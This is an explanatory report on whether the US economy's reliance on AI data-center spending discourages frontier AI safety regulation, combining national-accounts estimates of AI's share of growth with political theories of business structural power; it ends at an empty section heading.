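# US economic dependence on AI capital spending as a political constraint on AI safety regulation

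## The AI investment boom and the claim about regulation

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, a handful of American technology companies have spent very large sums on the buildings, chips and power supply that artificial intelligence runs on. By 2025 this spending was big enough to show up in US growth figures, and it became part of the debate over AI regulation. Some officials and investors argued that rules on the most capable AI systems would put the country's growth at risk. Critics concluded from the same figures that a government whose economy depended on AI spending would be unwilling to regulate AI.

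The economic half of the argument reached a wide public in the summer of 2025. On July 30 the research firm Renaissance Macro posted that AI spending had added more to growth in gross domestic product (GDP) so far that year than consumer spending had. *Spending on AI data centers is so massive* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported the estimate in *Fortune* a week later, and the magazine later changed the headline to make clear that the comparison concerned growth. Consumer spending is still about two-thirds of GDP, many times larger than spending on data centers. Other estimates of AI spending's contribution followed, and the best known, by the economist Jason Furman, was 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025.

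### What the money buys and who pays

AI capital spending, or capex, is the money companies put into long-lasting assets for AI, mainly data centers, servers, chips and power supply. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a representative campus for training AI models costs roughly $8.2 billion. Most of that, about $5.6 billion, goes to computing equipment, while the building takes $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion. The campus draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity over a year as 170,000 average American households use.

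Computers also age quickly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October 2026 that about 65 percent of its quarterly spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. A company will therefore have to replace much of its capacity within a decade just to maintain it.

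The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated from company accounts that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their guidance for all of 2026 totals $720 billion to $740 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, as Chittum (2026) also reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. In *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, the trade journalist Chang (2026) put the four-company total at nearly three times its level two years before.

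Most of the climb is recent. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein 2026) tracks a slightly wider group of six companies that adds Oracle and SpaceX. Their quarterly capex grew sevenfold after ChatGPT's launch and threefold after the start of 2025, reaching an annualized rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures imply roughly $36 billion a quarter at the end of 2022, $83 billion at the start of 2025 and $250 billion in late 2026. Spending was therefore less than half its later level when the argument about dependence took off.

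The four companies' 2026 total is a little over 2 percent of US GDP, which is somewhat more than $30 trillion. This comparison is rough. It can overstate AI investment in the United States because the companies spend some of the money abroad and some on things other than AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in a Federal Reserve staff note titled *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's gross property and equipment at the end of 2025, since Amazon also builds warehouses. The comparison can also understate the investment, because hyperscalers increasingly lease data centers, and headline capex can miss what a landlord has built for them. Klein's second measure uses the national accounts to count all business spending in the United States on computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells. That spending was 2.5 percent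 of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a steady 1.3 percent between 2009 and 2024. Both figures include ordinary office computers, so the difference of 1.2 percent of GDP is probably the better gauge of the boom itself.

Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI investment to grow much more. If developers complete the pipeline he projects, investment will average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the American canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecoms booms took in their day.

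For years the hyperscalers could pay for their capital spending out of their own earnings, but that is ending. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the capex of five companies (the four above and Oracle) at about $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. The 2026 total would be the first to exceed their combined operating cash flow. Free cash flow, the money left after capex, fell at Fitzgerald's four companies from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

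The hyperscalers are borrowing to fill the gap. According to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026), they issued about $120 billion of corporate bonds in 2025, up from a yearly average of $28 billion from 2020 to 2024, and exceeded the 2025 total within the first half of 2026. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found that the price of insurance against default on hyperscalers' debt had risen, most of all for those with weaker credit ratings. Hyperscalers also rent data centers from developers, who borrow from private credit funds, insurers or pension funds to build them. Meta, for instance, is putting up a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas and will then rent the sites. Because of arrangements like these, many more people than the shareholders of a few technology companies would lose money if AI spending fell.

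The companies that build AI models and the companies that pay for data centers are only partly the same. Alphabet and Meta do both. Amazon and Oracle, by Klein's account, mainly sell computing capacity to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable models, have mostly rented capacity, though both are preparing to invest heavily in their own. A law that binds model developers would therefore affect much of this capital spending indirectly, by changing how much computing those developers want to rent.

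### How GDP adds up

GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. Statisticians build it up from who buys the output:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + (exports − imports)

Consumption is what households buy, and investment is what businesses put into equipment, software, buildings and inventories, plus new housing. A server rack in a data center counts as investment. Imports are subtracted because the other categories already include them. If a company buys $1 million of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $1 million, and GDP does not change. This import adjustment matters a great deal for AI because so much of the equipment comes from abroad.

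A contribution to growth is the number of percentage points that one kind of spending adds to the GDP growth rate. It is very close to that spending's share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. Spending that makes up 2 percent of GDP and grows by 50 percent contributes one percentage point. A small, fast-growing category can therefore add more to growth than a huge one that is barely growing, which is how data center spending could contribute more than US consumer spending in early 2025.

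In the third quarter of 2026, for example, GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision to consumer spending and to stronger business investment, including the AI buildout. The middle column below lists the contributions to growth from Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate* (2026). The right column shows each contribution's share of growth, calculated by dividing that contribution by the sum of them all.

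| Component | Contribution (percentage points) | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumption | 2.78 | 65% |
| Investment | 3.74 | 87% |
| Government | 0.97 | 23% |
| Exports minus imports | −3.21 | −75% |
| Total | 4.28 | 100% |

It is true but misleading to say, based on this table, that investment accounted for 87 percent of American growth. Investment includes houses and unsold goods, and some of the equipment counted in the investment row was imported, so it is also part of the −3.21 in the trade row. Writing about the first estimate for that quarter, the economist James Hamilton noted in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment contributed a lot, but that much of the money was spent on imported goods, so the net contribution was more modest.

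Another weakness of shares is that they balloon when total growth is small. The economy grew at a rate of only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, so a contribution of one percentage point from AI spending would have been five times total growth. The same contribution would have been less than 25 percent of total growth in the third quarter of 2026.

The spending's contribution to GDP growth also does not measure what the country would have lost without it. If the hyperscalers had built less, some of the electricians, credit and electrical equipment would have gone to other projects. Lichtenberg's article suggested that GDP might have shrunk in 2025 without the data centers, but adding up the national accounts cannot establish whether it would have.

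### What a safety rule can demand

"Regulating frontier AI" can refer to requirements that vary greatly in how burdensome they are. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A safety rule here means a legal duty on their developers meant to reduce serious harm, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control.

The lightest such duty is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish how it assesses and limits dangerous capabilities, and perhaps the results for each new model. Incident reporting is more demanding because the developer must detect serious failures and report them to an authority by a deadline. Outside testing gives independent evaluators access to the model, which takes time and can produce unwelcome findings, although the developer may still be free to release it. Licensing requires permission before release,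 and a regulator can withhold it while a finished and expensive model earns nothing. Limits on training go furthest, and could cap the computing power used to make a model or impose a waiting period before the next one.

Governments can also remove rules. In the United States, states have done much of the lawmaking on AI. Through preemption, the federal government can override or block state laws without replacing them.

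The economic stakes depend heavily on how strict the regulation is. A duty to publish a safety policy seems unlikely to alter a $200 billion construction budget. A cap on training would directly reduce demand for chips, though perhaps by less than it seems, because data centers also run finished models for users. Fitzgerald thinks the four hyperscalers will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, barring "some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". Pacing, a deliberate slowing of AI development, is among the strictest forms of regulation. An argument that "regulation" would endanger the economy is therefore incomplete without specifying which rule would do so.

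### Four links in the claim

The constraint claim holds that economic dependence on AI spending made governments reluctant to regulate frontier AI. It sounds like a single idea, but it joins four statements:

1. US growth and household wealth depend on AI capital spending.
2. Safety rules would cut that spending.
3. Officials believe that they would.
4. That belief changes what officials do.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next. National accounts bear on whether growth depends on AI spending. Stock market data bear on wealth and the wealth effect, which is the change in household spending that follows a change in the value of what people own. Downturn scenarios help estimate how much growth would be lost if the spending stopped, which the national accounts don't show.

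Even if the US economy depended completely on AI spending, that would not show that safety rules would cut the spending. The most direct evidence is how share prices react to proposed rules, because prices move when investors revise their expectations of future profits. The companies' own accounts also offer some hints. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. When equipment is scarce, a rule that slightly reduces demand may shorten the wait for it without reducing spending. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had also signed commitments for $924 billion in future purchases, which it could not easily drop. But borrowing has made the boom more sensitive to expectations, and a rule that frightened lenders could do more damage than its direct costs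 alone would.

Officials' public statements are the main evidence of what they believe, but a politician who dislikes regulation on principle, or wants to please a donor, also has good reason to talk about growth. To judge how the belief affects policy, we can look at which rules passed, which failed or were weakened, and whether the timing followed the economy. Rivalry with China, lobbying and a general dislike of regulation could produce the same decisions. Polls and elections help separate these explanations because they show how much pressure voters put on officials to act.

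More of the chain is visible in trade policy. In 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on many imports but exempted servers, circuit boards and other data center hardware. In an October 2025 Bloomberg explainer republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), the economic writer Joseph Politano argued that the AI boom would be impossible at the tariffs carmakers and homebuilders paid, and that the administration likely did not want to "kill America's golden geese". A tariff directly raises the price of a server, so the threat to spending is fairly easy to calculate, and the exemption is documented. The motive is Politano's inference, though a plausible one. With safety rules, the motive is just as hard to observe, and the threat to spending is also disputed.

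The constraint claim is easily confused with the growth argument, which White House officials were making by November 2025. The growth argument is that governments should avoid or weaken safety rules because such rules would endanger AI-led growth. Whether it is right depends on how much the economy relies on AI spending and how rules would affect that spending. The constraint claim is an explanation of why rules are missing, and it is often made by people who want more of them. A person can consistently reject the growth argument and accept the constraint claim, because officials may act on a fear that has little basis. In that case, better economic figures might reduce the fear. If the fear is well founded, better figures will not help, and a government that wants strict rules has to find a way to bear their economic cost.

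## Theories of why governments protect industries that growth depends on

In the 1970s, political scientists and sociologists developed the best-known theories of why governments go easy on industries they need. They were trying to explain why elected governments, even left-wing ones, seldom pushed through reforms that business disliked. Structural power is the influence a business has because officials fear it will invest less, whether or not it lobbies. Instrumental power is the influence a business gains from lobbying, donations and personal access to officials. The claim that US economic dependence on AI capital spending constrains safety regulation is about structural power.

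### Investment as a veto

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, observed that business executives make many of the most important decisions in a market economy, including what to build, where to build it and how many people to hire. A government can't order them to invest, so it has to offer inducements. In his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*, quoted in Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom wrote that an official who understands this need not be "bribed, duped, or pressured" to give business a privileged position.

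Lindblom sharpened the argument in a 1982 essay, "The Market as Prison", which Ferguson and Rogers reprint in *The Political Economy*. He argues that when a government proposes a reform that would lower profits, companies prudently cancel or postpone some of their plans. Jobs disappear, and voters blame the officials rather than the executives. The officials lose office, or they foresee this and drop the reform. No executive has to intend the punishment, and it can begin before the reform takes effect because companies act on what they expect. In Lindblom's town, a chemical plant gave off a bad smell and irritated people's eyes, but officials hesitated to act because the plant might move to another state.

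The sociologist Fred Block had reached a similar conclusion in a 1977 essay, "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule", reprinted in *Revising state theory* (Block 1987). Block argued that most capitalists understand little beyond their own profits, disagreeing with fellow Marxists who thought capitalists knew what they wanted from government and made sure they got it. Officials serve capitalists even without such direction, in Block's view, because a shrinking economy reduces tax revenue and public support for the government and makes it harder for the state to borrow. They therefore try to maintain business confidence, which is companies' combined judgment of whether political and economic conditions favor investment. Block considered lobbying, donations and the like secondary to this pressure.

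Block described how a reforming government could fall, using a composite of twentieth-century cases that included Chile under Salvador Allende. A left-wing party wins an election, and speculators sell the country's currency because they expect inflation. If the government presses on, money leaves the country, and the government imposes controls on prices, imports and currency. The controls frighten domestic companies too, so investment falls, unemployment rises, and the government loses power in an election or a coup. Block thought this could happen without a conspiracy, though conspiracies may also occur.

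Block was writing about business confidence across a whole economy, and AI is one industry. A safety rule could alarm AI investors without worrying a supermarket chain, and some companies would welcome the cheaper credit and electricity if data center construction slowed. Block also expected officials to take a broader view of the economy than any single capitalist does. So the theory applies to AI only if a drop in AI spending would damage employment, tax revenue or household wealth across the economy.

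AI investment is also unusually concentrated. A handful of hyperscalers dominate it, whereas Lindblom and Block had many separate business decisions in mind. Officials can ask the hyperscalers directly how a rule would change their plans, and they have an obvious reason to exaggerate the effect. This makes structural and instrumental power hard to tell apart in practice, since a lobbyist's warning about lost investment works best on an official who already believes the investment matters.

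### When a tax lowers investment and when it does not

Lindblom and Block both assumed that reforms which cost business money will often reduce investment. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined that assumption with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* and concluded that, with the right taxes and transfers, a government can divide income between workers and owners almost however it likes without stopping private investment. But a policy that does no harm once in force can still reduce investment before then if investors expect it.

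A government can take money from owners without discouraging investment by taxing the profits they take out of a company and sparing the profits they put back in. As a simple illustration, with figures that do not come from Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, suppose a company has earned $100. It can pay this to its owners now, or buy equipment that will return $110 in a year and pay them then.

| Tax | Owners' money if paid out today | Owners' money in a year if the company invests | Return from investing |
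| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100 | $110 | 10% |
| 40% on all profits | $60 | $63.60 | 6% |
| 40% on uninvested profits, already in force | $60 | $66 | 10% |
| 40% on uninvested profits, starting next year | $100 | $66 | −34% |

With a tax on all profits, the government takes $40 at once, the company invests the remaining $60, and the government then takes 40 percent of the $6 gain. The return falls to 6 percent. If the owners could earn 8 percent elsewhere, they would not buy the equipment.

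A tax that falls only on uninvested profits leaves the return at 10 percent, because the government in effect bears 40 percent of the cost of the equipment, by giving up tax today, and collects 40 percent of the proceeds next year. The tax makes the owners poorer, but they have as much reason to invest as they would without it.

The last row shows the same tax in the year before it starts. Owners can have $100 now or $66 later, so they take the money and the company doesn't buy the equipment. Once the tax is in force, investing pays 10 percent again if owners expect the tax to stay the same. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, similarly found that letting investors move money abroad tightened the limits on taxing capital only if investors expected taxes to rise.

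The comparison fits testing and disclosure rules better than it fits a cap on training. A government could offset the cost of testing and disclosure, perhaps with tax relief or faster permits for data centers. Lindblom noticed that American governments did this with environmental controls by attaching new tax benefits to them. A cap on training is harder to offset because it forbids some of the activity that companies are investing in. Compensating the owners would not restore demand for chips to train the forbidden models.

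The point about anticipation applies more easily to AI. A company that orders servers in 2026 has to guess which rules will apply over their working life. A bill that stays pending for years could do the industry more damage than it would after passing. In that case, a government worried about investment would have a reason to settle the rules quickly as well as a reason to avoid them. Expectations can also raise spending temporarily, if companies that foresee a cap on training rush to finish a model before the cap takes effect.

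Some evidence suggests that governments respond to investment. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Low business investment was associated with cuts in the tax burden on corporations, and the cuts were larger in economic crises. This is consistent with Lindblom's and Block's theories, although cutting a tax is different from leaving an industry unregulated. The finding is harder to apply to the AI boom, because Swank's governments made concessions when investment was low, while AI investment in 2025 and 2026 was high and rising. If structural power explains American policy in those years, officials were responding to a fall in investment that they feared but that had not happened. Their beliefs about that risk would then matter more than the investment figures.

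### Why business still loses

The theory has trouble explaining why business loses political fights quite often. Culpepper (2015) wrote in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* that earlier scholars had struggled to reconcile these losses with the state's supposed dependence on capital. David Vogel had raised the problem in 1987 in *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power*. From the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, Congress passed a series of environmental, consumer protection and workplace safety laws that much of American business opposed, so any veto business had was unreliable.

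Vogel later argued that business has the least political power when the public takes prosperity for granted, and the most when people worry about the economy's long-term strength. On that view, an AI boom should make regulation easier. Dependence on AI spending would constrain regulation only if officials saw the boom as fragile or thought the rest of the economy was too weak to manage without it.

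Lindblom answered the objection that business sometimes loses by arguing that the market represses change without stopping it altogether, and that companies sometimes learn to live with reforms they opposed. The effect should also be strongest on proposals so threatening that nobody puts them forward, which a count of votes in Congress will miss. This is reasonable, but it can make the theory impossible to refute, because any law that passes can be explained as tolerable to business and the absence of a law can be treated as evidence of business power.

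Researchers can avoid this problem by saying beforehand where structural power should be strong and where weak. Fairfield (2015), in *Structural power in comparative political economy*, drew on policymaking in Latin America to argue that scholars must define and measure structural power carefully. Assessing it together with instrumental power can then help explain why business gets its way on some policies but not others.

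Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), a study of the origins of the American welfare state, that the political influence of business depends partly on which level of government makes policy. As long as states made social policy, each had to worry that employers would move to a cheaper neighbor. Business remained as important to the economy during the Great Depression, but decisions shifted to Washington, where the threat to move to another state carried much less weight. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935 although many employers disliked it.

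*The Structural Power of Business* (Marsh, Akram and Birkett, 2016) links renewed interest in business power to the concessions that banks won in the 2008 financial crisis. *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) examines the terms of the bank rescues. The US government pressed the largest banks to accept public capital, including banks that did not want it. The banks gave in because their future income depended on the American market and its regulators. In Britain, HSBC could refuse to join an industry-wide scheme because it earned most of its revenue abroad. Both countries badly needed a working banking system, but a bank had this kind of leverage over its government only if it could do without the domestic market.

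Culpepper and Reinke also showed a single bank deliberately using its position, whereas Lindblom described punishment that happens automatically. Culpepper expected later research to focus more on particular states and large firms and less on advantages that all businesses share. That focus suits AI, where much depends on a few companies.

Existing permit procedures can delay even a company that a government badly wants. Tesla invested about €5 billion in a car factory in the German state of Brandenburg, whose annual output is about €74 billion, and planned to start with 12,000 employees. Blokland uses the project as an example of Lindblom's privileged position, and describes how warmly state ministers treated the company's owner, Elon Musk. But Tesla missed its planned July 2021 start of production, and at the start of 2022 it still had only provisional permits because environmental tests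 and local objections were unresolved. The procedures already existed, so Brandenburg's ministers did not need to pass a new law to slow Tesla down. Frontier AI had few comparable procedures when the boom began, so supporters of safety rules had to win a new political fight for each rule.

### Structural power in writing about AI

Several recent works on AI companies use "structural power" in a different sense, taken from the political economist Susan Strange, who meant the power to shape the frameworks others have to act within. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that companies with privileged access to capital can build infrastructure faster, influence which technologies get priority and profit from everyone who later depends on them. A company could have this kind of power over a country where it invested nothing, because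 businesses there relied on its models. Evidence that AI companies have structural power in Strange's sense therefore doesn't necessarily show that dependence on their investment constrains regulation.

*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) also draws on Strange, and argues that states have an incentive to remove barriers for AI companies because AI adds to national power. Companies have encouraged this thinking by tying requests for lighter regulation to rivalry with China, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts more weight on instrumental power. It predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint and warns that they may use their own systems to sway public opinion.

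These accounts all predict weak regulation, but their other predictions differ. If officials are motivated by national security, they should protect the developers of the best models even if those developers spend little. If they are motivated by growth, they should care about construction and equipment orders whatever they are for, and should lose interest in protecting the industry once its spending shrinks. If lobbying explains the protection, it should track what companies spend on politics more closely than what they spend on data centers.

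### Whether AI companies can leave

A common fear is that strict rules will send the industry abroad. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes a dilemma for governments, in which too little regulation may expose citizens to risk and too much may limit innovation or drive it elsewhere. How likely the industry is to leave depends on what it would have to move.

A company cannot move a finished data center, and the servers it could move will soon need replacing. Its credible threat is to put the next data center, or the next generation of servers, somewhere else. It would still need a site with a great deal of electricity, and it may need permission to bring in the chips, since Washington can restrict where advanced American-designed chips go. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) similarly argues that private firms decide what to build and with what safeguards, but that states can still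 control strategic inputs and regulate markets.

The labs that develop models could move more easily, since they mostly rent their computing and their main asset is skilled people. They would still need investors, chips and customers. Culpepper and Reinke's test is whether a lab could do without the American market. OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not, which makes them more like the American banks of 2008 than like HSBC.

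The law can also be written so that moving doesn't help. Farrell and Newman (2015), in *Structuring Power*, argue that governments can change companies' exit options, either by extending the reach of their own rules or by reshaping the rules of other countries. A testing requirement for every model sold in the United States would also apply to models sold there by a developer in Dubai. Individual American states can do something similar. Hacker and Pierson's argument suggests that states would be more timid than Washington because companies can easily choose between them. That is likely to be true for taxes on data centers, but less likely for a disclosure law that covers any large developer doing business in the state, since a developer couldn't avoid the law by putting its servers in another state.

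The threat to leave should therefore be a weak argument against disclosure or testing requirements. It is a stronger argument against a training cap that only one country adopts, because a developer could train its model elsewhere and foreign competitors could exceed the cap. But Lindblom's argument doesn't depend on companies leaving, since they can also stay in the United States and build less.

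### Public attention and the true cost of a rule

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper argued that business gets its way most easily on technical questions that voters ignore. AI safety could easily be one of these. Voters notice a recession, but they will probably never know that a testing requirement prevented an accident. An official who expects blame for lost jobs and no credit for prevention will be cautious about new rules. As voters pay more attention to AI, doing nothing also becomes risky, and the fear of lost investment should count for less. But that attention may go to issues voters encounter in daily life, such as electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, rather than to risks such as biological weapons. Structural power might then hold back frontier safety rules long after it has stopped holding back other AI rules.

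Officials may also get bad information about what a rule will cost. Lindblom noted that Chrysler blamed environmental regulation for most of its financial difficulties, a claim he thought almost certainly false. He added that business people often predict disaster from regulations they know they can accept. Such warnings are harder to check in AI because, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* observes, the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do.

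*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this kind of gap makes it hard for regulators to avoid deferring to the companies they regulate, and treats it as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. The gap could equally be a reason for governments to build more expertise of their own. A government that tests models and sees companies' compliance costs doesn't have to rely on their claims about what a rule would do. Light rules could also make stricter ones easier to pass. If a disclosure law takes effect and spending keeps rising, officials have less reason to believe the next warning that a similar law would reduce it. They would learn much less about a cap on training, because a disclosure law doesn't test the effects of a cap.

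### Why dependence could lead to more supervision

Modern economies depend heavily on banks, which are among the most closely supervised businesses. Governments supervise them partly because of that dependence, since a bank failure can hurt people who never dealt with the bank. In 1933 Congress created federal deposit insurance and put new restrictions on banks in the same law, and it tightened supervision again after the 2008 crisis. By this logic, officials who believe the economy depends on AI should want to supervise AI companies more closely.

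Block had to explain why the state's role in the economy grew through most of the twentieth century even though business confidence usually suffers when it grows. In his account, officials facing strong public pressure weigh the risk of damaging business confidence, the threat that public anger poses to their position, and the power they would gain from new responsibilities. If they make concessions, they tend to choose the ones that offend business least and enlarge their own powers most. For AI, this suggests they would be much more likely to impose disclosure duties or create a government testing body than to limit training.

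Block also thought the business veto failed in major wars, severe depressions and periods of postwar reconstruction. In a depression, companies have already stopped investing, so their threat to stop loses its force just as the public is demanding action. Swank's finding that corporate tax cuts were larger in economic crises seems to contradict this, but it covers 1965 to 1984, a period with recessions and no depression. The industry might therefore win concessions during an ordinary slump in AI spending but face regulation after a collapse. In wartime, governments put military production ahead of private investment, and officials can justify new controls as patriotic. If rivalry with China came to resemble wartime mobilization, Block's theory would predict more state control over AI companies, even though the companies have cited that rivalry to ask for lighter regulation.

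The comparison with banks is limited because bank supervision protects what the economy depends on banks for, which is safe deposits and a supply of credit. The closest equivalent for AI would be supervision of the debt behind data centers, which would not stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. Economic dependence gives officials a reason to adopt safety rules only if they think an AI accident could end the boom, for instance by scaring away customers and lenders. Companies might then support some rules too. Block noted that corporations often need government to stabilize the conditions they work in, even though they want to make their own decisions, and that some welcome regulation because it hampers competitors. An AI developer that already tests its models carefully loses little from a law requiring testing, and could lose a lot if a careless rival caused a disaster.

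## National accounts: how much of US growth came from AI investment

Estimates of AI investment's share of US growth in 2025 range from "basically zero", according to economists at Goldman Sachs, to 92 percent, which Jason Furman of Harvard calculated for the first half of the year. Nearly all the estimates start from the same government statistics, and they differ mainly in whether they subtract imported equipment. GDP counts only what a country produces, so the import-adjusted figures come closer to measuring AI investment's contribution. Most of those that cover several quarters fall between about 15 and 35 percent. That is a large share for spending that makes up a few percent of the economy, but by these estimates most growth came from elsewhere.

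### Before and after imports

Furman, like Renaissance Macro before him, added up two categories in the national accounts, information processing equipment and software. Lichtenberg (2025) reported the result in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. The two categories made up only 4 percent of GDP, but without them the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. Actual growth averaged about 1.6 percent, which implies that they contributed about 1.5 percentage points. Furman did not subtract imports.

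Other estimates that ignore imports were lower than Furman's. Morgan Stanley's wealth management arm put the contribution of data center spending to GDP growth at about one percentage point, and J.P. Morgan put it at 1.1. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by three Bank of Italy economists (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga 2026), gives figures that imply a similar contribution. Furman's two categories added 7.6 points to the growth of private fixed investment in the first quarter of 2025 and 4.5 points in the second. Private fixed investment is about 18 percent of GDP, so the categories added an average of about 1.1 points to GDP growth, a little over two-thirds of the total. The research firm Evercore ISI got 70 percent. Furman's 92 percent therefore looks high even for a figure that ignores imports. One possible reason is that inflation-adjusted amounts for different categories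 don't sum exactly to the total when some prices, such as those of computers, have moved very differently from the rest.

Carpinelli and colleagues found that subtracting technology imports cut AI investment's contribution to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the net contribution over the nine months at around 20 percent of growth, but dividing the sum of their three quarterly contributions by the sum of the growth rates they used (−0.6, 3.8 and 4.3 percent) gives closer to 15 percent. Goldman Sachs concluded that imports had offset nearly all of the contribution for the year.

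Renaissance Macro's comparison with consumer spending barely holds up, and only before imports are subtracted from AI investment. According to official figures as of early 2026, consumer spending added 0.4 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.7 in the second, an average of slightly more than one point. That is about equal to AI investment's contribution before imports are subtracted and more than double its contribution afterwards.

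*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, counts research and development and data centers in addition to the usual two categories. Its estimate of 39 percent of GDP growth covers the first nine months of 2025 and is easily confused with another estimate for the first half. The nine months include a third quarter in which the economy grew quickly and AI investment slowed. Bank of Italy figures for the same period imply about 32 percent for the two narrower categories before subtracting imports, so the 39 percent was probably also calculated before subtracting imports.

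In another widely repeated estimate, S&P Global found that data centers and related technology accounted for 80 percent of growth in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025. Unlike GDP, private domestic demand leaves out trade, government spending and inventories. It counts a server imported from Taiwan in full because it doesn't subtract imports.

Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, published by the Dutch bank ING in August 2026, gives the clearest comparison of ways to measure AI investment's share of growth. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, all information processing equipment, software and data center construction together accounted for 50 percent of US growth. Replacing the whole equipment category with computers alone lowered the share to 44 percent. Subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors lowered it to 36 percent,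 which Knightley reduced to "around a third" because some of the investment had nothing to do with AI.

Higher estimates continued to appear. In November 2026, Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* credited AI with 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 2 percent growth over three quarters. Both numbers are cumulative, so the contribution is about 1.7 points at an annual rate. A contribution that large would be hard to reach after subtracting imports.

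| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | No | 92% |
| Evercore ISI | First half of 2025 | AI-driven investment | No | 70% |
| Patro and Rubinton | First nine months of 2025 | The same as Furman, plus research and data centers | Probably not | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | The same as Furman | Yes | 15–20% |
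| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | About 0% |
| Knightley | Year to mid-2026 | Computers, software, data centers | Yes | 36% |
| Apollo | Three quarters to late 2026 | AI investment, mostly software and computers | Probably not | 65% |

### What counts as AI investment

The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to use categories that predate the boom. Information processing equipment includes servers, but also medical instruments, photocopiers and printers. "Computers and peripheral equipment" is narrower but also includes ordinary office machines. The two are easy to mix up. In covering the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) put growth in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent, while *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) gave the same figure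 for computers and related equipment.

Including non-AI software distorts estimates of AI investment more than including photocopiers does. American companies invested roughly three times as much in software as in computing hardware in 2025, and much of that went to systems such as payroll and accounting. Software is also largely produced domestically, so subtracting imports barely reduces the total. An estimate that subtracts imports can therefore still be too high if it treats all growth in software as AI. Knightley assumes that AI explains most of the increase in software spending, and concedes that this probably overstates the result.

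Another method extends the pre-2023 trend and counts only the spending above it. Soto and colleagues, the Federal Reserve staff economists, describe this method but warn that it becomes less reliable over time, as more happens that the old trend could not have captured.

These estimates also count only the building of data centers, not what the data centers sell. A household's chatbot subscription adds to consumption, and a foreign company that rents American computing power adds to exports. Carpinelli and colleagues argue that such sales could soon rival the investment. By their calculation, a rack of advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to put into service, including its share of the building. It then rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. The rental estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every rack is busy and that customers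 pay list prices. Other companies also buy much of the output as an input, and that part reaches GDP only through what those companies sell.

GDP can also be compiled by adding up the value each industry produces. By this measure, technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40 percent of growth in that half-year. These industries include plenty of computing work unrelated to AI, so the 40 percent is better read as the technology sector's share of growth than as AI's.

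### The first quarter of 2026 worked through

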